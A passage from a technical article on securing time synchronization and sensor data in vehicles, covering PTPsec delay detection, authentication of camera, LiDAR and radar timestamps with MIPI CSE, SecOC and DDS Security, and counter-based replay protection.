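The workshop could also let the devices measure the new delay once, check it against the expected cable length and then lock in that value. Whichever method it uses, the tool that writes these settings needs its own authentication, because anyone who can enter a false delay or raise the threshold can shift the clock without altering any messages. The approach also assumes a closed network. Shah and Kumaraswamy note that the 2011 edition of gPTP doesn't cover devices that owners plug in themselves, so a trailer with its own sensors, for example, would need separate treatment.

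### Late Sync messages

A limit on the measured link delay doesn't stop an attacker who delays only the Sync messages, because that measurement stays normal. The receiver has to compare the time it gets with the time its own clock predicts. A 20 ppm clock drifts by 2.5 µs between Sync messages, so a sudden change of 5 ms, which is 2,000 times larger, can't be drift.

*Concept for TimeSlave*, a design from the open-source vehicle software project Eclipse S-CORE, includes a configurable threshold for such jumps. The November 2025 release of AUTOSAR's *Specification of Time Synchronization* added limit checks on the rate correction, which makes a clock run slightly faster or slower. Such a limit also restricts how quickly late messages can pull a clock away from the correct time.

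Slow changes can stay within both limits, since the device has to accept at least the drift of its own crystal. If it allows 20 ppm, the clock could move 5 ms in a little over four minutes, as fast as it might drift without corrections. With a limit of 1 ppm, the same shift would take 83 minutes, but an ordinary crystal's frequency may change by more than 1 ppm as the sensor warms up. These checks can't detect a delay that is already present when the vehicle starts, because it causes no jump and no change of rate.

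Researchers who protect power grids also have to deal with delay attacks. Cabana, Youssef and Debbabi list thresholds, guardian clocks and path asymmetry checks as current defences, and propose a machine-learning detector. A guardian clock monitors PTP messages without adjusting itself to them and compares their time with another reference. Finkenzeller and colleagues object that it protects only the path it is on, so it would miss a delay on the cable to one sensor.

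### PTPsec: comparing two routes around a loop

PTPsec measures the asymmetry directly. It requires two routes between the master and the receiver that share no cable. A message can then travel out on one route and back on the other, and its sender can time the round trip with its own clock. A second round trip runs in the opposite direction.

To continue the example, suppose the main route takes 0.5 µs each way, plus an added delay of 2 µs towards the sensor, and the spare route takes 0.7 µs each way. Going out on the main route and back on the spare one takes 2.5 + 0.7 = 3.2 µs. Going out on the spare route and back on the main one takes 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2 µs. Subtracting the two totals cancels the spare route's 0.7 µs and leaves 2 µs, which is the asymmetry of the main route. The clock is wrong by half of that, 1 µs, and the receiver can correct it.

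If the measurement used separate messages, an attacker could delay only the clock messages and leave the measurement alone. PTPsec prevents this by making the clock messages part of the loop:

1. The master sends a Sync on the main route, and the receiver immediately returns a measurement message on the spare route.
2. The receiver sends a delay request on the main route, and the master immediately returns a measurement message on the spare route.
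3. Further messages carry the recorded times, and the receiver calculates both round trips after subtracting the time each device took to respond.

Any delay that shifts the clock now also changes one of the round trips.

Finkenzeller and colleagues tested this with two PCs whose network cards timestamp messages in hardware. A third computer on the main route delayed selected messages, while a direct cable served as the spare route. An oscilloscope compared the two clocks independently of the network. When Sync messages arrived 500 µs late, the receiver's clock was wrong by 250 µs, yet ordinary PTP reported an offset of zero. PTPsec measured an asymmetry of 500 µs. When the delay was in the other direction, it measured the same value with the opposite sign. It also tracked a delay that grew gradually over 400 seconds. Correcting for the measured asymmetry removed the clock error.

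If a clock is off by 250 µs, the oncoming car gets only 1.4 cm closer in that time, so PTPsec is more sensitive than perception requires. Its reaction time matters more. At one round per second, the measured asymmetry took fewer than five rounds to match the real clock error, and a vehicle at 100 km/h covers up to 139 m in that time. At eight rounds per second, five rounds would take about 0.6 s, but this has not been tested.

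The experiments demonstrate detection in three scenarios but give no rates for missed attacks or false alarms. In theory, PTPsec treats any nonzero asymmetry as an attack, but real equipment needs some tolerance, particularly with MACsec. EANTC's *PTP over MACsec*, a page on interoperability tests, warns that encryption and decryption make delays vary and differ between directions.

Spare routes add little traffic. An ordinary PTP round takes four messages, and each spare route adds four more. With one spare route and eight rounds per second, that is 32 extra messages per second for each sensor, or about 26 kbit/s at roughly 100 bytes per message.

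### Would it work in a car?

The cables are a bigger obstacle than the traffic. A network without loops has only one route to each sensor, and extra links between the switches don't help if the sensor has a single Ethernet port. The earlier network of one grandmaster, two switches and nine sensors needs 11 cables. To give every sensor two separate routes, the carmaker would have to connect the grandmaster and each sensor to both switches, which takes 20 cables and sensors with two ports. Finkenzeller and colleagues note that some standards, such as Time-Sensitive Networking (TSN) for Ethernet with predictable timing, already require redundant routes, so related applications could use PTPsec at no extra cost.

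One spare route is enough to detect an attack on either route, but it doesn't show which one is delayed. If the attacker delays messages on the spare route, correcting the clock would introduce an error. A vehicle with only one spare route should therefore treat a detected delay as an alarm and leave the clock uncorrected. An attacker on both routes can also make the delays cancel out. With two spare routes, the receiver can identify the attacked route if at most one is under attack.

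*Securing the Precision Time Protocol with SDN-enabled Cyclic Path Asymmetry Analysis* (Finkenzeller, Fucks and colleagues, 2025) extends the method with software-defined networking (SDN), in which a central controller sets the routes through the switches. The controller searches for separate routes, directs messages along them and recommends where a new link would improve security. In simulations and on a hardware testbed, the method scaled to larger networks and detected both constant and growing delays. A car's network rarely changes, so the recommendations would probably be most useful during design, when the carmaker can still add a cable.

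PTPsec also extends general PTP, in which the receiver sends delay requests to the master. gPTP instead measures the delay on each link separately, so a carmaker would have to adapt the protocol and retest it.

Both the delay limits and PTPsec assume that no switch is compromised. Finkenzeller and colleagues allow the attacker to control any number of cables, but no device that takes part in the protocol. A compromised switch can hold a Sync message for 5 ms, report a holding time of 12 µs and attach a valid authentication tag to the message, while the link delays on either side remain normal. The receiver may notice if this error appears suddenly, but to detect one that grows slowly, it needs a source of time that doesn't pass through that switch.

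## Authenticating each sensor frame together with its timestamp

Correct clocks don't protect a timestamp after the sensor has written it. Any device or program on the route to the fusion computer can replace the timestamp unless the sensor data has its own authentication tag or digital signature.

### What the tag has to cover

One tag should cover the measurement, the timestamp, the sensor's identity and a counter. Leaving one out gives an opening even to an attacker who has no key:

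| Left out of the tag | What the attacker could do |
|---|---|
| Timestamp | Give an old scan a new time |
| Measurement | Put an old scan under a current timestamp |
| Sensor identity | Pass off the left camera's image as the right camera's, if both use the same key |
| Counter | Resend an unchanged message whose timestamp still looks acceptable |

The first two gaps both result in an old scan with a new timestamp, the combination that made the simulated vehicle crash in tests by Shahriar and colleagues. Separate tags for the scan and its timestamp wouldn't prevent this, because an attacker could combine a valid scan from one message with a valid timestamp from another. *The Birthmark Standard* (2026), a design for authenticating photographs, avoids the same problem by tying each certificate to the hash of one image, so the check fails if someone attaches the certificate to a different image.

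A counter is useful even though the timestamp also changes with every message, because the receiver checks the timestamp against its own clock. If an attacker has set the vehicle's clocks back, an old message can look current, but its counter value is still too low.

### Where to compute it

An authentication tag can't protect data from changes made before a device computes the tag, so the best place to compute it is inside the image sensor or LiDAR. The next best place is the sensor's control unit, followed by the software that carries messages between programs.

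This order matters for cameras because most send their pixels to the processor over CSI-2, a standard camera interface. *Signing Right Away* (Jang, 2025) points out that the basic version of CSI-2 neither encrypts nor authenticates the pixels. An attacker with physical access to the connection could substitute another video, and the processor would accept it as its own camera's. A control unit that signs frames on arrival would sign the substitute.

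Messaging software, or middleware, handles the data later still. ROS 2 usually sends its messages through the Data Distribution Service (DDS), a general standard for exchanging data between programs. *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes how software first converts the sensor's output into a ROS message, which DDS then turns into a string of bytes and sends. DDS can therefore add a tag only after a compromised driver has had the chance to change the timestamp.

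Some sensor data has no timestamp until software on the computer adds one. On NVIDIA's DRIVE computers, the camera driver adds the timestamp, and in Shahriar and colleagues' test network, programs stamped their messages when they published them. An authentication tag from the image sensor would protect the pixels but not a timestamp added later. Such a vehicle needs one tag for data sent from the sensor to the computer and another for messages between programs, and its security also depends on the driver that connects the two.

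### MIPI's camera security specifications

The MIPI Alliance, the industry group that maintains CSI-2, has published four specifications for protecting the camera connection. Its *MIPI Camera Security Framework* gives an overview. Camera Service Extensions (CSE) 2.0, released in April 2024, adds authentication tags to the image data and can encrypt it. Two more specify how the components authenticate each other and which options they should support. According to Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *What's New in MIPI Security*, the fourth came out in December 2025 and protects the commands that the computer sends to the camera. These commands matter for timing because they can change settings such as the exposure.

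The protection extends from the sensor chip to the processor that uses the data, so the chips that forward it don't need keys. MIPI Alliance's *Introducing the MIPI Security Framework* contrasts this with MACsec, which protects each link separately.

Pisipati and Elias, in *Enhancing Automotive Security and Safety through CSEv2.0 Test Vector Validation*, show how a sensor computes the tag over a packet's header and contents. In their worked example, the calculation also includes an extended frame number and a number that identifies the source, so an attacker without the key cannot change either.

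Public descriptions of CSE don't mention a capture time. A tag over the whole frame covers the time if the sensor writes it into the frame, but CSE can't protect a time that the driver adds later. According to MIPI Alliance's *MIPI CSE*, only members can obtain the full specification, so an engineer should ask the camera's supplier whether the sensor or the driver adds the time.

The supplier should also state the CSE version. CSE 1.0 had only safety functions. MIPI Alliance's *CSE Adds Functional Safety to Automotive Image Sensor Data Streams* lists these as a checksum, a frame counter and a message counter. They detect transmission errors and lost or duplicated frames, but they use no key, so an attacker can forge them.

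Even version 2.0 lets a camera protect only some lines or pixels of each frame, or none, to save power and heat. The unprotected lines could then come from a different moment, and the frame would still pass the check. For sensor fusion, the tag should cover the whole frame. Encryption protects privacy but does not help protect the timestamp.

Chip designers can now buy this function as a ready-made block. Neustadter and Kalra (2026), in *Securing Camera Data*, describe one from the design company Synopsys that supports up to 16 separate security configurations, so each camera can have its own key. They say it doesn't reduce speed but give no measurements.

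### A LiDAR that authenticates its own timestamps

Hesai's *Pandar128E3X v4p5 User Manual* documents an optional "signature" at the end of every data packet. It is actually a 32-byte shared-key tag computed with HMAC-SHA256, a standard way to combine a secret key with a hash. The tag covers the measured distances, the date and time to the microsecond, and the packet's sequence number. Because the LiDAR both writes and authenticates the timestamp, the receiver can detect any change made to the time after the packet leaves the sensor.

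The LiDAR adds the tag only after the user has set a key and started a session. The packet format has no field for a serial number, and the tag doesn't cover the network address. The receiver therefore can't be sure which LiDAR sent a packet unless each one has its own key.

In its default mode, this LiDAR rotates ten times per second and fires every 0.1°, filling one packet per firing, or 3,600 packets per scan. The driver software checks the packets, assembles them into a scan and gives the scan a single timestamp. The LiDAR's tag doesn't cover this timestamp, so a compromised driver could still falsify it.

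### SecOC for short messages

Many radars send their measurements in short messages over CAN. AUTOSAR's Secure Onboard Communication (SecOC) can authenticate these messages and those on other vehicle networks. Wiemer, Mutter and colleagues (2025) write in *Beyond Ethernet* that hundreds of millions of automotive systems have used SecOC.

AUTOSAR's *Specification of Secure Onboard Communication Protocol* (2024) defines the input to the tag as three items in a fixed order:

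data identifier | protected part of the message | complete freshness value

The data identifier is a 16-bit number that is unique to each kind of protected message, so a tag from one radar's message fails verification on another radar's. The tag covers the timestamp only if the timestamp is in the protected part of the message. Carmakers can leave some of the message unprotected, so an assessor has to check this. Even if the freshness value is a time, it may differ from the capture time.

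To save space, the sender can transmit only part of the tag and part of the freshness value. One of AUTOSAR's standard profiles uses 24 bits of the tag and 8 of the freshness value, and another, intended for CAN, uses 28 bits of the tag and 4 of the freshness value. Both add 4 bytes, half of what a classic CAN message can hold. A third profile uses a 24-bit tag and no freshness value, so it cannot detect a replay.

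Short tags are easier to guess. AUTOSAR cites guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, that tags of 64 bits or more generally give sufficient protection. With a 24-bit tag, one random guess in 16.8 million succeeds. An attacker making 1,000 guesses per second would succeed about once every 4.7 hours, so the receiver should report repeated failures long before then.

SecOC also has an override that lets a receiver accept messages that fail verification. This may help during development, but an assessor should confirm that the override is off in the finished vehicle.

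### DDS Security and SROS2

DDS Security extends DDS with authentication, encryption and access control. ROS 2 developers use the SROS2 tools to create the necessary keys, certificates and permission files. At start-up, the programs check each other's certificates and agree on keys, and DDS then attaches a tag to each message. The permission files specify who may publish on each topic. The attacker in Shahriar and colleagues' simulation impersonated the LiDAR, which a program can't do without permission to publish on the LiDAR's topic.

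The header of a ROS sensor message contains the timestamp and the name of the sensor's coordinate frame. DDS treats the header as part of the message contents, so the authentication tag covers the timestamp and frame name along with the image or points. DDS keeps its own sequence number outside the contents, and the tag covers that number only if the developer extends the protection beyond the contents.

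The certificates identify a DDS participant. According to *The Three Dimensions of ROS 2 Middleware* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ROS components loaded into the same process share a participant. A compromised component in the LiDAR driver's process can therefore publish with the driver's identity, so the driver should run in a process of its own.

Lee and colleagues also note that ROS 2 has fully supported Zenoh as an alternative to DDS since 2025. DDS Security doesn't apply to Zenoh, so developers who switch a vehicle to Zenoh need to set up Zenoh's own protection.

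SROS2 has had flaws too. In *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2* (2022), Deng, Xu and colleagues analysed a formal model of it and found four vulnerabilities that could let an attacker gain permissions or read confidential data. They report that the ROS 2 developers acknowledged the findings and adopted a suggested fix, so an engineer should use a current version and check that it includes the fix.

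Configuration is probably the more common problem. Shahriar and colleagues write that industry-grade driving software, including Autoware, commonly keeps ROS 2's unprotected default. Even with security switched on, ROS 2 starts a program unprotected if it can't find the program's keys, unless the developer has chosen the strict setting.

The four mechanisms cover different parts of a message:

| Mechanism | Measurement | Timestamp | Sensor identity | Counter |
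|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPI CSE 2.0 | All or part of the frame | Only if the sensor writes it into the frame | Source number | Frame number |
| Hesai's packet tag | Whole packet | Yes | Only through a separate key | Packet sequence number |
| SecOC | All or part of the message | If it is in the protected part | Data identifier | Freshness value |
| DDS Security | Whole ROS message | Yes, as set by the driver | Participant's certificate | If protection extends beyond the contents |

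### Tags or signatures

All four can use shared-key tags for sensor data. SecOC also supports digital signatures, but AUTOSAR expects most carmakers to use tags because tags need smaller keys than signatures for the same level of security.

| | Shared-key tag | Digital signature |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Usually 16 or 32 bytes, 3 or 4 in SecOC | 64 bytes for common elliptic-curve methods, and the sender can't shorten it |
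| Computing time | One pass over the data | One pass over the data, plus a much slower public-key calculation |
| Key storage | A secret key in the sensor and every receiver | A secret key in the sensor only, with a public key in each receiver |
| Who could have forged the message | Anyone who holds the shared key, including receivers | Only someone who can use the sensor's private key |

The receivers must also protect the public key, because an attacker who replaces it can sign false data with a different private key.

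Forgery by a receiver matters little if a camera shares its key only with the fusion computer, because an attacker who controls that computer can already change the data after the check. It matters more if a LiDAR sends the same packets to two computers, since one could impersonate the LiDAR to the other. DDS Security can optionally prevent this by adding a separate tag for each receiver.

A signature is also better evidence after a crash than a shared-key tag. The tag can't prove to an investigator that the data came from the camera, because the vehicle's computer could have produced the tag itself. Jang's design therefore signs the finished image so that outsiders can check it, whereas MIPI's protection ends at the processor.

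For live data, it works well to combine certificates with fast tags. At start-up, the sensor proves its identity with a certificate and private key, and agrees on a temporary shared key with the receiver. It then uses the shared key to compute a tag for each frame. DDS Security works this way, and MIPI's framework supports this approach through SPDM, an industry protocol for authenticating hardware components. MIPI also allows the manufacturer to install a shared key in advance, which avoids certificates but requires both ends to hold a secret from the beginning.

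### What it costs in data and time

The table compares the extra data for typical messages, not counting additional headers. The camera frame has 1,920 × 1,080 pixels at 12 bits each.

| Data | Size before protection | What the sender adds | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR packet | 1,200 bytes | 16-byte tag | 1.3% |
| LiDAR packet | 1,200 bytes | 64-byte signature | 5.3% |
| Hesai packet | 861 bytes | 32-byte tag | 3.7% |
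| Camera frame | 3.1 MB | One 16-byte tag | 0.0005% |
| Camera frame | 3.1 MB | A 16-byte tag for each line | 0.6% |
| Classic CAN message | 4 bytes | 4 bytes of tag and freshness value | 100% |

The Hesai packet size, 893 bytes of data, comes from a copy of a Pandar128 manual on ManualsHive. It matches the total size of the fields in Hesai's own manual plus the tag.

The extra data is small except on classic CAN. The number of calculations is a bigger obstacle to using signatures. At 36,000 packets per second, the Hesai LiDAR would have 28 µs to sign each packet, and the receiver would have to verify them at the same rate. Signing once per scan would reduce the rate to ten signatures per second, but the receiver couldn't check the first points until the scan was complete, 100 ms later.

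Cameras can also send either one tag per frame or more frequent tags, which let the receiver detect a change sooner. The authentication method must be fast enough for the camera's data rate. At 30 frames per second, the camera in the table produces 0.75 Gbit/s, and one with four times as many pixels produces 3 Gbit/s. MIPI offers AES-CMAC for sensors with limited hardware, typically below 2 Gbit/s, and AES-GMAC for faster sensors with dedicated circuits.

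Authenticating a frame after timestamping it makes the data older when it reaches fusion, but doesn't affect the timestamp's accuracy. For example, if a processor can authenticate 1 GB per second, a 3.1 MB frame takes about 3 ms at each end. This delay counts towards the limit on the data's age, not the 5 ms limit on timing error.

*Real-Time Patient Monitoring with Heterogeneous Systems Using DDS-Based Communication* (2026) tested DDS Security in a medical system, using encryption and authentication tags together. On wired Ethernet, the average delay rose noticeably for 32-byte messages because security adds a fixed overhead to every message. In other wired tests, the delay varied about as much with security as without, and the operating system's scheduling caused most of the variation. Protecting small messages in batches reduced the overhead per message.

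*Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) measured the mean delay of ROS 2 messages over a million samples, with and without DDS Security and an encrypted tunnel (VPN). It warns that using both together could add the most delay and computing load. These results suggest that the fixed overhead will hardly matter for images and LiDAR scans, which are far larger than 32 bytes. A carmaker still has to measure the total delay with full-size data on the vehicle's own computers.

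### If the sensor itself is compromised

None of these mechanisms stops an inside attacker who controls the sensor unit, because the false timestamp arrives with a valid tag, the right identity and the next counter value.

Checking the image afterwards doesn't solve this either. *The Birthmark Standard* defends against compromised camera firmware by repeating the camera's reported image processing on 100 small, randomly chosen patches and comparing the results. This can reveal altered pixels, although it may miss a small change outside the patches. A false timestamp doesn't change the pixels, so the comparison wouldn't detect it.

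Storing the key in protected hardware limits the damage. Jang cites the security firm ElcomSoft, which extracted private signing keys from the firmware of Canon and Nikon cameras and so undermined their whole image authentication systems. If the key can't leave the hardware, an attacker can use it only while controlling that device. But the hardware will still authenticate a false time if compromised firmware supplies one.

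The timestamp therefore also has to come from protected hardware. In Jang's design, trusted hardware sends the time directly to a trusted execution environment, which signs it with the image, so the main operating system can't change it. A sensor can go further if one of its circuits reads the clock at capture and passes the time straight to the circuit that computes the tag. A compromised control unit or driver then couldn't authenticate a false time, and neither could the sensor's firmware if it had no write access to the timestamp.

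If a sensor's firmware can write the timestamp, the vehicle can at least check which firmware the sensor is running. Neustadter and Kalra write that MIPI's framework supports this check, called attestation. Attestation can detect replaced firmware at start-up, but it may miss an attacker who later exploits a flaw in the genuine firmware.

Even when a sensor protects both the key and the timestamp, the timestamp can be wrong if the sensor's clock is wrong. The Hesai LiDAR's web page shows whether its clock is locked to PTP, is still catching up, has lost its source or is running freely, but the data packet has no dedicated field for this status. A packet can therefore have a valid tag while the LiDAR's clock is drifting, and the receiver has to obtain the clock's status separately.

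## Using sequence numbers to reject replayed and reordered sensor data

A fusion computer can recognise a replayed scan only if it keeps a record of what it has already accepted. If the LiDAR numbers its messages and the authentication tag covers the number, the computer needs to store only the last number it accepted. It accepts a new message only if the tag is valid and the number is higher than the stored one, and then stores the new number.

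The receiver must check the tag before it stores the sequence number. Otherwise anyone on the network could send a forged message with a very high number, and the receiver would reject every genuine message after it. AUTOSAR's *Specification of Secure Onboard Communication* (2024) therefore has receivers update the stored value only after the tag check succeeds.

### Strict order or a small window

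Ethernet networks with several routes can deliver messages out of order, and the strict rule then discards genuine data. AUTOSAR describes an alternative in which the receiver keeps a list of recently accepted numbers. The receiver also accepts a lower number if it is within a set distance of the highest one and isn't on the list.

Suppose a LiDAR sends ten scans per second and the receiver has just accepted scan 41. Scan 42 arrives late, the network loses scan 44, and an attacker replays scan 43.

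| Scan that arrives | Strict rule | Window of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | Accept | Accept |
| 42, late | Reject | Accept, because it is unused and within 4 of 43 |
| 45 | Accept | Accept |
| 43, replayed | Reject | Reject, because it is on the list |
| 46 | Accept | Accept |

Both rules reject the replay, and with either one the lost scan shows up as a gap in the sequence numbers. The strict rule often suits sensor fusion better because a late scan has lost much of its value, and the ROS matching policy that works without a tolerance window already requires each sensor's messages to be in order.

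A wider window gives an attacker more time to hold a message back, though the list still catches repeated messages. If an attacker had intercepted scan 44, a receiver with a window of 4 would accept it until scan 49 arrived, up to 500 ms after scan 44 was due. AUTOSAR allows windows of up to 255, which at this rate is more than 25 seconds. In a second version of the rule, the receiver stores a fixed number of accepted values and uses the smallest as its limit. Every lost message then moves the limit further back, so a fixed distance is easier to justify.

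Without a list of used values, a wider window lets replays through. *Deterministic Runtime-Adaptive CAN Routing Diversity for Replay Attack Mitigation* (2026) simulated a defence that switches between 500 routing patterns and rejects messages that follow an outdated one. With no tolerance for synchronization errors, about 0.2% of replays got through, as expected by chance with 500 patterns. With the widest tolerance, just under 3% got through.

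### Sending only part of the counter

A counter long enough never to repeat takes up too much space in a short CAN message, so SecOC lets the sender transmit only the lowest bits of the freshness value. The receiver works out the rest from the last value it accepted.

Suppose the sender transmits 8 bits, and the last full value was 1,000, which is 3 × 256 + 232. If the next message carries 235, the receiver assumes that the upper part hasn't changed and gets 3 × 256 + 235 = 1,003. If the message after that carries 5, which is lower than 235, the lower part must have started again from zero, so the receiver adds one to the upper part and gets 4 × 256 + 5 = 1,029. It then checks the tag using this full value.

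If an attacker now replays message 1,003, the receiver gets 235 again and calculates the full number as 4 × 256 + 235 = 1,259. The sender computed the tag for 1,003, so the check fails.

A counter with more bits takes longer to repeat. The second column is for a sensor that sends ten messages per second, and the third is for the Hesai LiDAR, which sends 36,000 packets per second.

| Counter length | Repeats after, at 10 per second | Repeats after, at 36,000 per second |
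|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 1.6 s | 0.4 ms |
| 8 bits | 25.6 s | 7 ms |
| 16 bits | 1 h 49 min | 1.8 s |
| 32 bits | 13.6 years | 33 hours |
| 48 bits | About 890,000 years | 248 years |

The time until the full counter overflows limits how long the vehicle can use one key. AUTOSAR requires that the counter never overflow while the key stays the same, so a 32-bit counter would suit the slower sensor but not the LiDAR. The time until the transmitted part of the counter wraps around is roughly the longest interruption after which the receiver can still work out the full value. If the sender transmits 8 bits, the receiver can miss at most 255 messages in a row.

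*Replay-Protected Authenticated Encryption for CAN FD with Ascon-AEAD128 and Flash-Persisted Freshness* (2026) describes a scheme that sends 16 bits of a 48-bit counter with each message, so the receiver can miss up to 65,535 consecutive messages and still recover the full counter. There is little reason to shorten the counter on Ethernet, because a complete 64-bit value adds only 8 bytes, or 0.7%, to a 1,200-byte LiDAR packet.

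### Trip, reset and message counters

SecOC leaves the choice of freshness value to a separate piece of software, the freshness value manager. The simplest manager keeps one counter for each kind of message. SecOC's Profile 3, which AUTOSAR intends for CAN, divides the value into several counters:

- The trip counter goes up when the device that manages it starts, wakes up or resets, and when the driver switches on the ignition. It has at most 24 bits.
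- The reset counter goes up at regular intervals, for example every second, and starts again with each trip. It also has at most 24 bits.
- The message counter goes up with every message and starts again whenever the reset counter changes. It has at most 48 bits.

The trip, reset and message counters can't total more than 64 bits, so the engineer has to shorten at least one of them. The manager regularly broadcasts the full trip and reset counters in an authenticated synchronization message. An ordinary message carries only 4 bits of freshness, typically two from the reset counter and two from the message counter. The reset bits show the receiver whether the sender has moved to a new reset period, and the message bits help it rebuild the full message counter.

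If the tag check fails, the receiver can try the next plausible counter value, up to a configured number of attempts. This helps after lost messages, but each attempt gives a forged tag another chance to match. With three attempts, a random 28-bit tag is accepted about once in 89 million forged messages, compared with once in 268 million with a single attempt.

With this structure, only the trip counter has to survive a loss of power, so a device writes to permanent memory once per start instead of once per message. AUTOSAR's *Classic Platform Release Overview* (2025) lists R25-11 as the successor to the 2024 version described here. An assessor should find out which version each supplier used, since sender and receiver have to rebuild the counters in the same way.

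### Counters or timestamps as freshness values

The freshness value can also be a time that sender and receiver both take from the vehicle's synchronized clock. AUTOSAR notes that the message doesn't necessarily have to contain this time. No device needs to remember a separate counter for each sender, and a device that restarts can check messages again as soon as its clock is correct.

However, the receiver has to accept a range of times to allow for clock error and network delay. It will accept a message that an attacker repeats within this range unless it remembers which messages it has already accepted. The Hesai LiDAR sends 360 packets in 10 ms, so with a 10 ms range an attacker could repeat any of them. The clock's resolution must also be fine enough to give each message a different freshness value.

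A counter has no such range and doesn't need a clock. In *Extending AUTOSAR's Counter-based Solution for Freshness of Authenticated Messages in Vehicles*, Rosenstatter, Sandberg and Olovsson (2019) consider counters especially suitable for cars because sensors and control units rarely share a synchronized clock. Sensors on a gPTP network do share one, but a counter is still useful there because it exposes old messages after an attacker has set the clocks back.

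A time-based freshness value creates a circular dependency in messages that set the clock. Suppose a LiDAR's clock is an hour slow. If the LiDAR checked the time in each clock message against its own clock, it would reject genuine messages as an hour ahead and accept copies that an attacker recorded an hour ago. AUTOSAR's secured clock messages also need a freshness value, so the engineer has to make sure this value doesn't come from the clock the messages set.

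*SecureTime* (2017), a design for authenticating clock messages to many receivers, avoids the problem with a sequence number that starts at zero and increases by one per message. Each receiver stores one number and applies the strict rule, which discards any message that another has overtaken. This is an advantage for clock messages, because an overtaken message has had a longer delay than the others and would make the clock less accurate.

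Certificates can bring back the same dependency. AUTOSAR lists checking that a certificate is still valid as one use of secured time. If the clock messages themselves rely on certificates with expiry dates, a device with the wrong time may reject a valid certificate or accept an expired one. It is safer to start with installed keys and counters, set the clock, and only then use checks that depend on the time.

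### Restarts, overflows and new sensors

*CINNAMON* (2021), which proposes a module for SecOC, concludes that SecOC as designed stops every attack the paper lists except information gathering. That conclusion depends on the sender and receiver both keeping correct counters, which several ordinary events can disrupt.

A sender that restarts from zero after losing power reuses numbers the receiver has already seen, so the receiver rejects its messages. A receiver that loses its stored number is more dangerous because it may accept old messages as new. For Ethernet-style messages with a complete counter, AUTOSAR allows a receiver that doesn't save the trip counter to restart from the initial value. For sensor data, the specification should require the receiver to save the trip counter.

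If a device saved every sequence number at ten messages per second, a flash memory location that tolerates 100,000 writes would wear out in less than three hours. In *Replay-Protected Authenticated Encryption for CAN FD with Ascon-AEAD128 and Flash-Persisted Freshness*, the device instead saves a limit about 1,024 messages ahead of the current number and writes a new one before the counter reaches it. One memory location would then last about 2,800 hours of operation at the same message rate. After a restart, the device continues from above any number it used or accepted before. But if only the receiver restarts, it may be ahead of the sender and could reject genuine messages for up to 102 seconds unless the two resynchronize.

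Rosenstatter and colleagues calculated how soon a receiver using Profile 3 can regain synchronization after missing messages. In their example, the sender transmits two bits of an 8-bit message counter, and the receiver makes up to two extra attempts. The receiver recovers if it gets at least one of the next 12 messages, which span 240 ms at 50 messages per second. After a longer interruption, it may have to wait for the next synchronization message, up to 5.1 seconds after the last valid message. In that time, a vehicle at 100 km/h travels about 140 m without usable data from that sensor.

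Profile 3 has no message that lets a receiver request synchronization. Rosenstatter and colleagues added one and tested it on three automotive microcontrollers, one sending and two receiving. On a CAN bus with a load of 14%, the receiver was synchronized again 25 ms, on average, after it detected the loss of synchronization. For receivers to recover as quickly with regular broadcasts alone, the manager would have to send at least 20 per second.

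The manager increases a counter in response to these requests, so an attacker could replay them to use up the counter. This would take 4.2 years with a 28-bit counter and a limit of two requests per second. When the team sent the complete counter over Ethernet, the receivers needed no synchronization messages.

Rosenstatter and colleagues also criticise using one central manager, because its failure would affect every device that depends on it. For functions in the highest class of the road vehicle safety standard ISO 26262, the carmaker would need a second manager with different hardware and software. They prefer to let each sender manage its own counters.

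In *A Hardware Based Solution for Freshness of Secure Onboard Communication in Vehicles*, Gürgens and Zelle (2019) propose giving each CAN bus a single counter that increases with every message. According to Rosenstatter and colleagues, existing control units can't use it because their CAN transceivers lack the necessary functions. Gateways between buses would also add a delay, since they would have to check each message and compute a new tag with the next bus's counter.

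When the reset counter in Profile 3 reaches its maximum, it stays there, and senders also fix their message counter at its maximum. Every message then has the same freshness value, so receivers can no longer detect replays, as AUTOSAR acknowledges. AUTOSAR allows this because the vehicle may still need to communicate. A 16-bit reset counter that increases every second fills up after 18 hours. That is enough for most car journeys, but Rosenstatter and colleagues point out that some control units in heavy vehicles stay active for several days. A 24-bit counter would last 194 days.

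When a workshop replaces a LiDAR, the new one starts with a low sequence number, but the fusion computer expects a high one. The workshop could reset the fusion computer's stored number, but if the old key were still in use, the computer would again accept every message recorded from the old LiDAR. AUTOSAR assumes that devices reset their counters when they change keys. A workshop should therefore install a new key and reset the counter in the same authenticated step.

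These problems look different in operation, and the most dangerous ones may produce no error at all:

| Problem | What an engineer would notice |
|---|---|
| Sender restarts without its stored number | The receiver rejects everything from one sensor after a power interruption |
| Receiver restarts without its stored number | Possibly nothing, unless old messages make the timestamps jump back |
| Lost synchronization | Tag failures start after a gap and stop at the next synchronization message |
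| Full counter wraps to zero | The receiver starts rejecting genuine messages after a predictable running time |
| Counter stays at its maximum | A notice to the application, but no rejected messages |
| Sensor replacement without a new key and counter | Rejections begin at the first start after the repair |
| Window too narrow | Single messages disappear when the network is busy |
| Window too wide | No rejections, but some messages reach fusion late |

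SecOC's reports don't distinguish these cases well. The 2024 specification defines only two security events, a failed tag check and a missing freshness value, and both are still drafts. With a shortened counter, a replay causes a failed tag check, but so do a forged message and lost synchronization. The vehicle should therefore also log the sensor, the time since its last valid message and any recent restart.

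AUTOSAR warns that the override for making SecOC accept unverified messages may also give the freshness manager wrong results and so lead to incorrect freshness values. Engineers who use the override in development should resynchronize the counters before testing replay protection.

### Counters that catch only faults

Many vehicle messages already contain a counter because of AUTOSAR's end-to-end protection, a safety mechanism that detects communication faults. Its Profile 1 combines a 4-bit counter with an 8-bit checksum so the receiver can detect lost, repeated and corrupted messages.

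Neither uses a key, so an attacker can forge both. Even an unaltered replay can pass if the attacker times it well, since at ten messages per second a 4-bit counter repeats after at most 1.6 seconds. A supplier's statement that a radar has a "sequence counter" is therefore not evidence of replay protection unless an authentication tag covers the counter.

SecOC can save space by reusing the end-to-end counter as part of its freshness value. The tag then covers the counter, but its 4 bits are too few on their own, so AUTOSAR intends this option for use with a time-based freshness value. The time value must change before the counter repeats, which at ten messages per second means at least every 1.6 seconds.

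### Order without age

A counter shows that one message came after another but not how long ago the sensor sent it. So when the freshness value is a counter, AUTOSAR overstates when it says the tag gives high confidence that data reaches the receiver "at the time in which it is intended for".

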